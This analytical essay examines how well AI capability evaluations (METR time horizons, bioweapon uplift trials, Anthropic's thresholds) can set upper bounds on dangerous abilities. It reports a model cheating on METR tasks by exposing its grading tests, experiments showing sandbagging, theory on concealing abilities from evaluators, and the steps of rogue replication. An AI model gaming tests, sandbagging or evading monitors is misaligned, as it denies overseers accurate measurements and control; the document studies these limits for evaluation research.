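The upper limit on a model's horizon comes from the tasks it fails. Once it solves nearly all of the long tasks, the data fit both a success curve that falls just beyond them and one that falls much later. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the best models' horizons at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Even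 the choice of tasks in the middle of the range matters. When METR (2026) switched to a larger suite in January, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose by 55%.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

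| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.25–5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 | none given |

The data are consistent with horizons well above 20 hours for each of the 2026 models in the table, so the test results no longer support the exclusion METR made in 2025. They don't show that any of these models could automate AI research or replicate on its own, since METR never said that a 20-hour horizon would be enough.

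The three rows for GPT-5.6 Sol come from an evaluation that METR (2026) published in June. METR caught this OpenAI model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

METR normally scores runs in which the model cheats as failures. This makes sense when crediting a model only with what it has demonstrated, but not when setting an upper limit, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids this mistake, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval reached 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes is the most cautious option,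 but it gives no usable limit. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on comparison with existing models. If the best of them have not automated AI research, a model of similar ability probably won't either. The comparison can't show when the leading models as a group are approaching the threshold.

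Both METR's suite and AISI's hardest cyber range have become too easy to set an upper bound on what the best models can do. METR responded by adding longer tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could make new software tasks fast enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is twice METR's limit from a year earlier. At that rate, the length would reach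 about 127 hours in six more months.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does a threat need long tasks?

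Even a perfectly measured horizon would exclude a threat only if the threat required tasks longer than the horizon. METR's definition treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Some harmful projects may divide up in the same way. Rogue replication, for example, involves renting a server, copying files to it and paying the bill, which are all short tasks that a system with a horizon of an hour or two might manage. To exclude rogue replication by task length, an evaluator has to identify some part of it that is long and cannot be divided, such as keeping it going while other people try to shut it down.

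Repeated attempts can also get around a limit on length. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an independent 16% chance at each attempt on a 20-hour task, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts 83% of the time. In practice, retrying probably helps less. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have helped much with the tasks it always failed. But the tasks it always solved are also a problem for an exclusion bound, because a threat made up of such tasks would be feasible at a length where the average success rate is only 50%.

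Length is only one of the things that make a task hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In METR's data, difficulty also rises unevenly with length. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A projection that treats every doubling as equally hard may therefore be wrong if it covers a range where difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly.

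METR itself warns of many limits to its task-length measurements. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can check. The human times come from people who know little about the particular project, so someone familiar with it would probably finish sooner. METR found different horizons in different fields, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's further acknowledgment that, unlike real work, its tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, and rarely punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or endanger people.

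For an exclusion bound, it is an advantage if tests are easier than reality, as they were with the cyber ranges. There is good evidence that METR's tests are easier than ordinary professional work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, less than a tenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks. Using data like these, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

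Measured horizons can also understate what agents can do. The METR employee who doubted the new tasks points out that agents had already made progress on a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Such projects have very clear specifications and allow an agent to check its own work. Parts of a cyberattack are similar, since an agent can test whether an exploit works. A horizon averaged over many software tasks could therefore be too high for AI research, which needs judgement, and too low for the technical parts of rogue replication. An evaluator who wants to exclude both threats should measure a separate horizon for each, on tasks chosen to resemble it.

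For AI research, METR has also begun to measure the threat more directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, this exceeds the tenfold speed-up in METR's definition of the threat, but the estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and the company's measured rate of progress had only about doubled. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders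 cannot properly examine the discrepancy.

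## Human uplift as the single parameter

METR and AISI mostly test what an AI system can do alone. That suits threats that play out on computers, but making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and a person has to do it. Testers therefore ask how much better people do with the AI system than without it, which they call *uplift*. They usually measure it in a controlled trial, in which one group has the AI system and a comparable group has only the internet. The uplift is the ratio

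U = p_AI / p₀

where p_AI is the success rate with the AI system and p₀ is the rate without it.

The rest of the threat model determines the threshold for the uplift ratio U. Suppose that *n* groups will try to make a weapon over the next ten years, and that each would succeed with probability p₀ unaided. If an AI system multiplies that probability by U, it adds n × p₀ × (U − 1) expected successes. For example, if there are ten groups with a 1% chance each, an uplift of 2.8 adds 0.18 expected successes and an uplift of 5 adds 0.4. A decision maker who knows how much extra risk is acceptable can use this formula to calculate the highest acceptable U. The trial then has to show that the true ratio is lower.

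Such a threshold is only as accurate as the guesses used to set it. If the unaided chance of success is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same uplift adds a tenth as much risk. A trial also can't measure whether AI help would encourage more groups to try, which would raise *n*. The ratio can't exceed 1/p₀, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%, so a task that people often complete unaided can show only a little uplift.

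### Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 4

Few developers had published human uplift trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic used its trial to decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed.

Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter safeguards at each higher AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needs the ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, as part of the threat reasoning, that making such a weapon takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottlenecks. Experts told the company that AI models would contribute mainly by helping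 repeatedly over a long process, and much less by supplying single facts.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with the models in May 2025, sets numerical thresholds for uplift. An uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. A result between the two is inconclusive. Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, so other capable AI systems released since then do not reduce the measured uplift.

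Outsiders can compare a trial result with the 2.8 figure but can't check how Anthropic arrived at that figure. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, and it estimates real-world uplift with a probabilistic model that it does not describe in the system card. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how exactly the company had reached its conclusion about Opus 4.

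For the trial, Anthropic hired outside participants and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The participants did no laboratory work, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift | Upper limit if ± is the spread between people | Upper limit if ± is the standard error |
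|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 3.4 | 6.4 |

The last two columns, which are not from Anthropic, give approximate 95% upper confidence limits on the ratio, assuming that each group had nine people and that the ratio's logarithm is roughly normally distributed. There are two because Anthropic's description of the trial does not define the ±, and the limit depends on its meaning.

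For Opus 4, the upper limit on uplift is above 2.8 on either reading of the ±, so the trial did not exclude an unacceptable uplift. Comparing only the measured uplift of 2.53 with 2.8 would have cleared the model. Anthropic also concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic did rule out that need for Sonnet 4, which the trial supports at 95% confidence if the ± describes the spread between people, but not if it is a standard error.

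The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also named a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative danger threshold. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The ratio could therefore be used to rule out danger from a model, but hardly to establish it.

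Every participant also made at least one critical error. If a critical error means the plan would not have worked, then the success rate was zero in every group, and the uplift appeared only because the rubric gave partial credit.

Anthropic also had evidence from two long virology tasks that the models attempted alone. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, in the middle zone that calls for further evaluation. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, though it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

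Uncertainty was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that they apply to a model that has reached the threshold or that the company has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic called the step precautionary and left open a return to the weaker safeguards. A rule that treats uncertainty this way gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because a wide confidence interval counts against the model.

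### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. They set five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and gave no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

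The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 once OpenAI released it in August.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For similar novices and models, the result excludes an uplift factor above about 2.6 on the core sequence within eight weeks, but it does not exclude a doubling.

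The bound is fragile because so few people finished. If one more person with AI had completed the sequence, the two groups would have been nearly equal, and the same statistical method would have given an upper limit of about 3.1. In the physicists' terms, the observed limit is somewhat stronger than the trial's sensitivity because the AI group happened to do slightly worse than the control group.

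The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would multiply the success rate by about 2.7.

The same counts also bound the success rate. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% upper limit of 11.5%, by the Clopper–Pearson formula, on the share of such novices who would complete the core sequence with AI. A decision maker may care more about this limit than the ratio, because it bounds how many would succeed and not just how much they would improve. It still covers only the laboratory tasks in the trial.

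Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. A credible interval gives a probability for the uplift itself, which a confidence interval does not. If the model is right, there is about a 2.5% chance that the uplift on such a task exceeds 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at least a little.

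Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. Some people in the AI group might have finished with more time, so the bound may not hold for an attacker who can work for a year.

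It may not hold for a more skilled user either. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and the models often suggested wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. The trial is good evidence about untrained users, whose poor elicitation is part of the threat model, but weaker evidence about skilled ones, though participants who used AI more did no better on the cell task. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and newer models may well help more.

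### Why the trial says little about the 2.8 threshold

The laboratory trial, in which Opus 4 was one of the models, makes an uplift above 2.62 unlikely. That figure is below the 2.8 that Anthropic accepts, but the two ratios measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary for Opus 4.

Anthropic's ratio compares average scores for written plans, with partial credit, while the laboratory ratio compares the shares of people who finished. AI help could raise the average plan from 25 points to 63 without enabling anyone to finish. A small rise in average skill could also enable many people to finish, if they had all been just short of the skill needed.

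The tasks differ too. Anthropic's participants had to plan the whole route to a weapon, including how to get what they would need. In the laboratory trial, the equipment and materials were already there, and participants worked on separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. Hands-on skill mattered only in the laboratory trial.

The estimate of 1.42 is also for one typical task, and uplift can compound over several steps. If AI help multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three steps, given success at the earlier ones, it would multiply the success rate of the whole sequence by 2.9. The uplift on a long process could therefore exceed the per-task limit of 2.62. For the core sequence in the trial, the researchers' model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, partly because people without AI already did well at growing cells. A real project would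 have more steps, and nobody knows how much AI would help with each.

The laboratory trial bears on one of Anthropic's assumptions. Anthropic considered written plans much weaker proxies for the real world than its threshold required, but applied a similar threshold to them to be conservative. This is conservative only if AI helps people more with planning than with carrying out the work. The trial is consistent with that assumption, since models of the same generation gave at most a modest benefit in the laboratory. But a proper comparison of the two numbers would require deriving a threshold for completed laboratory work or running both kinds of trial on the same people.

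### From ratios to verdicts in 2026

Researchers expected arguments from inability to fail, and in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that this would happen "over the next year". Anthropic stopped relying on these arguments for novices and known weapons in its leading models with Opus 4, and it has not resumed doing so.

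Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 still listed the 2.8 threshold, but beside it was the 2.53 result from Opus 4. Anthropic had not repeated the trial for its newer and stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, which might qualify for weaker safeguards, and applies stricter safeguards to any model that is about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. This is a reasonable way to spend money on trials, but the published ratio doesn't measure how much the strongest models help.

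Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain one and use it.
- **CB-2** covers novel weapons, and the people concerned are well-resourced teams that lack rare expertise.

According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought in April 2026 that this model had probably crossed CB-1. The notes also describe the company's revised policy as putting less weight on a yes or no at each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic has since treated Claude Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It no longer tries to rule out uplift at the CB-1 level for these models, so it doesn't need an upper limit on uplift there.

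The case for releasing them rests instead on safeguards, which can also have gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on chats with contractors for eleven months.

Anthropic still makes an exclusion claim at CB-2, but with less confidence than before. The June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5* concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was also below CB-2 and posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

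These verdicts no longer rest on a numerical bound. Anthropic's summaries give them in words, without an uplift ratio or a confidence limit. The verdict on Opus 5, like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, relies on a comparison with another model, so any doubt about the verdict on Mythos 5 applies to it too. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. These can be informative, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

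The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording, read literally, is harder to meet. A model that significantly uplifts well-resourced attackers, as Mythos 5 could, comes close to meeting the old wording. If the threshold had been numerical, readers could have seen how far it moved.

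CB-2 would be hard to quantify. The natural trial would compare teams that have the AI system with teams that have a world-class specialist, on a long project that nobody should carry out. There are few such specialists, and even the laboratory trial with 153 novices, who were far easier to recruit, could only just exclude an uplift of 2.6. Testers can run smaller trials on harmless parts of the work. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes one on virology protocols, aimed at the level above ASL-3. To turn such a result into a bound on CB-2, testers would need evidence that the tested part is a bottleneck for expert teams, and a threshold for that part.

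## The view that tests show only what a model can do at least

When METR cleared GPT-5 in 2025 and Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, both took the limits they saw in a model's performance as evidence that it lacked an ability. Many researchers reject that inference because they think tests can establish only the least that a model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) stated this view early, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. The model then exploited 71% of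 the flaws on its first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Repeating the first test would not have revealed this, because the upper confidence limit accounts for chance variation between runs but not for a poor set-up. After 50 successes in 1,000 runs, that limit is a little over 6%, less than a tenth of what the model achieved with good scaffolding.

Testing each step of an attack separately doesn't solve the problem either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models can learn from material in their prompts, so a model that narrowly fails at every component skill might learn those skills during a real attack.

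The gap is sometimes narrower than it was for GPT-4 Turbo. In METR's tests, a bigger token budget hardly helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Barnett and Thiergart themselves suggest that future systems may need less scaffolding, because developers may train them directly to work independently, but they call this very uncertain.

### Ruling out misuse by people

Barnett and Thiergart do allow one kind of upper bound, because someone who misuses a model can use only the abilities that people know how to draw out. If evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out abilities and still cannot cause the harm, attackers cannot either, even though the model may have further abilities that nobody can draw out.

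This argument works only if evaluators consider every route an attacker might take and have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. Attackers who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could gain the same advantages, so the bound lasts only while the developer keeps the weights secure. An attacker can fine-tune a downloadable model such as GLM-5.2 as freely as a tester can, and has no deadline.

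Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a hostile state, and outsiders can't easily check because states keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less while models are no better than skilled people, since a state can use its own experts. It matters more once a model offers something new or makes attacks cheap enough to automate. In 2024 they judged that evaluations did not meet these conditions and were extremely likely to miss important routes or abilities.

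The exception for misuse could cover the insider at the power plant and the novice in the laboratory, but it does not cover rogue replication, in which an AI system acts for itself and may use abilities that its testers never found. METR's 2025 argument about rogue replication is therefore still open to the objection.

### When more effort may not help

Weak elicitation can leave a gap between a model's score and what it can do. Testers can narrow this gap by improving their elicitation and checking whether the score still rises, but a model that is sandbagging may keep underperforming however hard they try.

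Fine-tuning is the obvious remedy, because training a model on correct answers may bring out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the answers, as with known security flaws. It doesn't work for abilities that people don't have. If a model could find a class of flaw that no human has noticed, testers would have no examples to train it on.

Researchers have produced sandbagging in experiments. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to roughly imitate the abilities of a weaker one. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues, two of Anthropic's 2024 models appear to have underperformed because of a goal they acquired in training, although nobody had given them a goal for the task. These results establish that sandbagging can happen, but an evaluator can't infer from them how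 likely it is in a particular new model.

### Mahran's partition theory

Mahran tries to prove that no test of behaviour can rule out concealment. In the theory, the evaluator and the model each sort all possible inputs into groups, where a group contains inputs that the sorter cannot tell apart. This sorting is called a *partition*. The model is at least as sharp as the evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. The only axiom is that the model gives the same reply to inputs it cannot tell apart.

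A test consists of a set of inputs and, for each input, a set of acceptable replies. An evaluator can grade the test if inputs that look the same to the evaluator have the same acceptable replies.

Call the evaluator A and the model B, and write P_A(s) and P_B(s) for the groups into which they put an input *s*. Suppose B is at least as sharp as A. Each of B's groups then lies inside one of A's, so B can work out A's group from its own by some rule *h*:

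P_A(s) = h(P_B(s))

If a weaker agent draws only the distinctions A draws, its replies are E(P_A(s)) for some rule E. By Theorem 7, "emulation from above", B can produce exactly the same replies by computing E(h(P_B(s))), which ignores any extra distinctions B draws. But B cannot respond to distinctions it does not draw, so if two inputs look identical to B and have no acceptable reply in common, B must get at least one of them wrong.

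Mahran illustrates this with a judge who marks worked solutions by looking only at the final digit. A model that also reads the reasoning can reply as if it saw only the digit, and the judge cannot tell it from a model that sees only the digit. However, a model that misreads 8 as 3 fails on one of the two once the judge tries both. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning lets a willing model show that it can read it too, but a model that conceals this skill will still look just like one that lacks it.

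Corollary 17 extends the result to evaluators of any sharpness. If B is at least as sharp as a weaker agent C, B can copy C's behaviour exactly, and no one who observes only behaviour can tell them apart. If the copy is imperfect, an evaluator can notice only by testing an input on which their replies visibly differ. That difference would prove only that B is not C, since an honest model with unusual weaknesses might give the same replies as B.

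Testers must therefore assume that a model is *cooperative* to conclude from a failure that it cannot draw a distinction. Mahran defines a cooperative model as one that passes whenever its partition allows, which also requires it to know what the evaluator can tell apart. Mahran concludes that any safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability has to assume cooperation.

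The logic is sound, but the result is narrower than it first appears. Someone who sees only behaviour cannot tell apart two systems that behave identically. Theorem 7 adds that a sharper system always has a suitable set of replies available, but Mahran notes that the system may be unable to compute them, may not know how its target behaves, or may have no inclination to imitate it. The theory also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for performing a task. Mahran counts a system that can copy its prompt as drawing every distinction. Language models can do that, so their wrong answers usually reflect a lack of competence that the partitions don't describe.

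A model that imitated a weaker one exactly on every input would do no more damage than the weaker one for as long as the imitation lasted. The danger is that the model behaves like the weaker one only during tests, or that someone later changes it and unlocks the hidden ability. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether real use will include something that the tests did not.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

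*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) assigns a probability to this possibility. Inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. The shares can differ without any concealment. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on roads that rarely have snow, and the buyer lives where it snows all winter.

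Let L be the difference in expected harm between an input that triggers the behaviour and one that does not, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who draws *m* inputs at random from the test set and sees only the outputs will, in the worst case, misjudge the risk by an average of at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

As an illustration, if triggers appear in a fraction ε = 1/10,000 of test inputs and in half of inputs in use, and L = 1, a thousand tests leave an error of at least 11 percentage points. For a 95% chance of finding a trigger, the evaluator needs about 3/ε random tests, or 30,000.

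Testers can also search for triggers such as snow instead of drawing inputs at random. For evaluators who choose each input based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker limit, (εL/4) × (1 − mε). With the same values, the guaranteed error falls to about 0.002 percentage points. In the proof, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random and shows that they are then, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

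Careful testers can make a larger error only under the cryptographic assumption that users of the system can activate the trigger but no tester can do so with any feasible amount of computation. This describes a deliberately built backdoor better than an ability a model picked up in training. Srivastava's results therefore matter most to evaluators who test on convenient samples or suspect deliberate tampering.

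### Looking inside the model

Evaluators can also do more than observe behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the access that outside evaluators might get into three levels:

- **AL1.** They can send inputs and read outputs, and they receive minimal information about the model.
- **AL2.** They also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information.
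- **AL3.** They can examine its internal workings fully, fine-tune it, and receive comprehensive information.

Even at the first level, evaluators may be able to use a version that does not refuse requests and read the reasoning the model writes before answering. Charnock and colleagues say that this reasoning can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. The probabilities available at the second level make measurements less noisy. Fine-tuning matters most to the dispute because it changes the model, and Mahran's proof covers only a model that stays the same.

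Srivastava also finds that inspection can succeed where observation fails. With a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, an evaluator can estimate the risk to within an error e, with a probability η of missing by more, from

m ≥ (18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/η)

samples, where γ is the quality of the probe and cannot exceed 1. For a γ of 0.8, an error of ten percentage points and an η of 5%, about 15,400 samples are enough, however rare the trigger was in testing. The evaluator still needs a good probe and samples that resemble real use. Mahran adds that a probe can confirm that a model draws a distinction, but can establish the opposite only if it loses none of the information it reads.

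Evaluators can also compare several independent records, such as the model's answers, its written reasoning and a system log that it cannot alter. A model that controls only one of these records can then hide only what all the others miss. Mahran's proof of this assumes that the evaluators check the records against each other and that the model does not disturb the ones it does not control. Asking the model to explain itself adds little, because the model also writes the explanation.

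Outside evaluators often get little access and time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the evaluation organization Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Wider access also creates risks. Evaluators could leak weaknesses in the safeguards, and deeper access could make it easier to steal the weights. This would give attackers the advantages that Barnett and Thiergart want reserved for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with access controls and audit records like those in other industries.

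### A low probability of concealment

An exclusion bound at 95% confidence does not claim that concealment is impossible. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability *q* that a model is hiding an ability, and has methods that would reveal a hidden ability with probability *d*. If those methods find nothing, the probability that the model is hiding it becomes

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If *q* is 10%, the probability falls to 2.2% when *d* is 80% and stays at 10% when *d* is zero. In Mahran's proof, *d* is zero as long as testers only observe behaviour and the model imitates perfectly. In practice, people disagree about how likely such a model is and how often methods that go beyond observation would expose it.

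Anthropic addressed the first of these in its Risk Report of August 2026. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* calls Claim 1, "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", the most important claim in the report. Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control a model. The claim covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, "Model 2", as of July 15, 2026.

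Much of the report's case on misalignment depends on Claim 1. Anthropic has not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models that it trained in similar ways. It takes this as evidence about Mythos 5 and Model 2 because it believes it would have noticed such misalignment. If models could act covertly, this evidence would be much weaker.

Claim 1 sets an upper bound on an ability, so the sceptics' objection applies to it as well. A model that was good at evading oversight could conceal that skill. Anthropic's earlier reports indicate the kind of evidence it considers relevant. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined opaque reasoning (thinking that does not appear in the text), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes the evidence on Claude Opus 4 as strongly reassuring about harms that would take long,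 reliable and undetected work, and less reassuring about other harms.

Such evidence is somewhat useful if models get better at concealment gradually, since a model that is only starting to conceal things should make mistakes that testers notice. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can rely on such warnings. An early sign may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or between two scheduled evaluations.

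Anthropic also trained some models to be pervasively misaligned, and their behaviour was not subtle. Anthropic says it has been less confident in this argument since the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It acknowledges elsewhere in the report that sandbagging is hard to detect, and that the company had not reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at AISI.

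Another part of the case is that Anthropic expects a misaligned model to make several harmful attempts, some where monitors can see, and so to get caught. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of discovery, there would be an 89% chance of at least one discovery in ten attempts. The calculation also depends on Claim 1, because a model that could recognize where monitors were watching would avoid them every time.

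Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability, which made it less confident in one of its assessments of Model 2, probably the one about automated AI research rather than covert abilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, presuming that the company had not silently left out the worst. Outside readers have to assume that Anthropic is cooperating, just as Anthropic has to make a similar assumption about its models.

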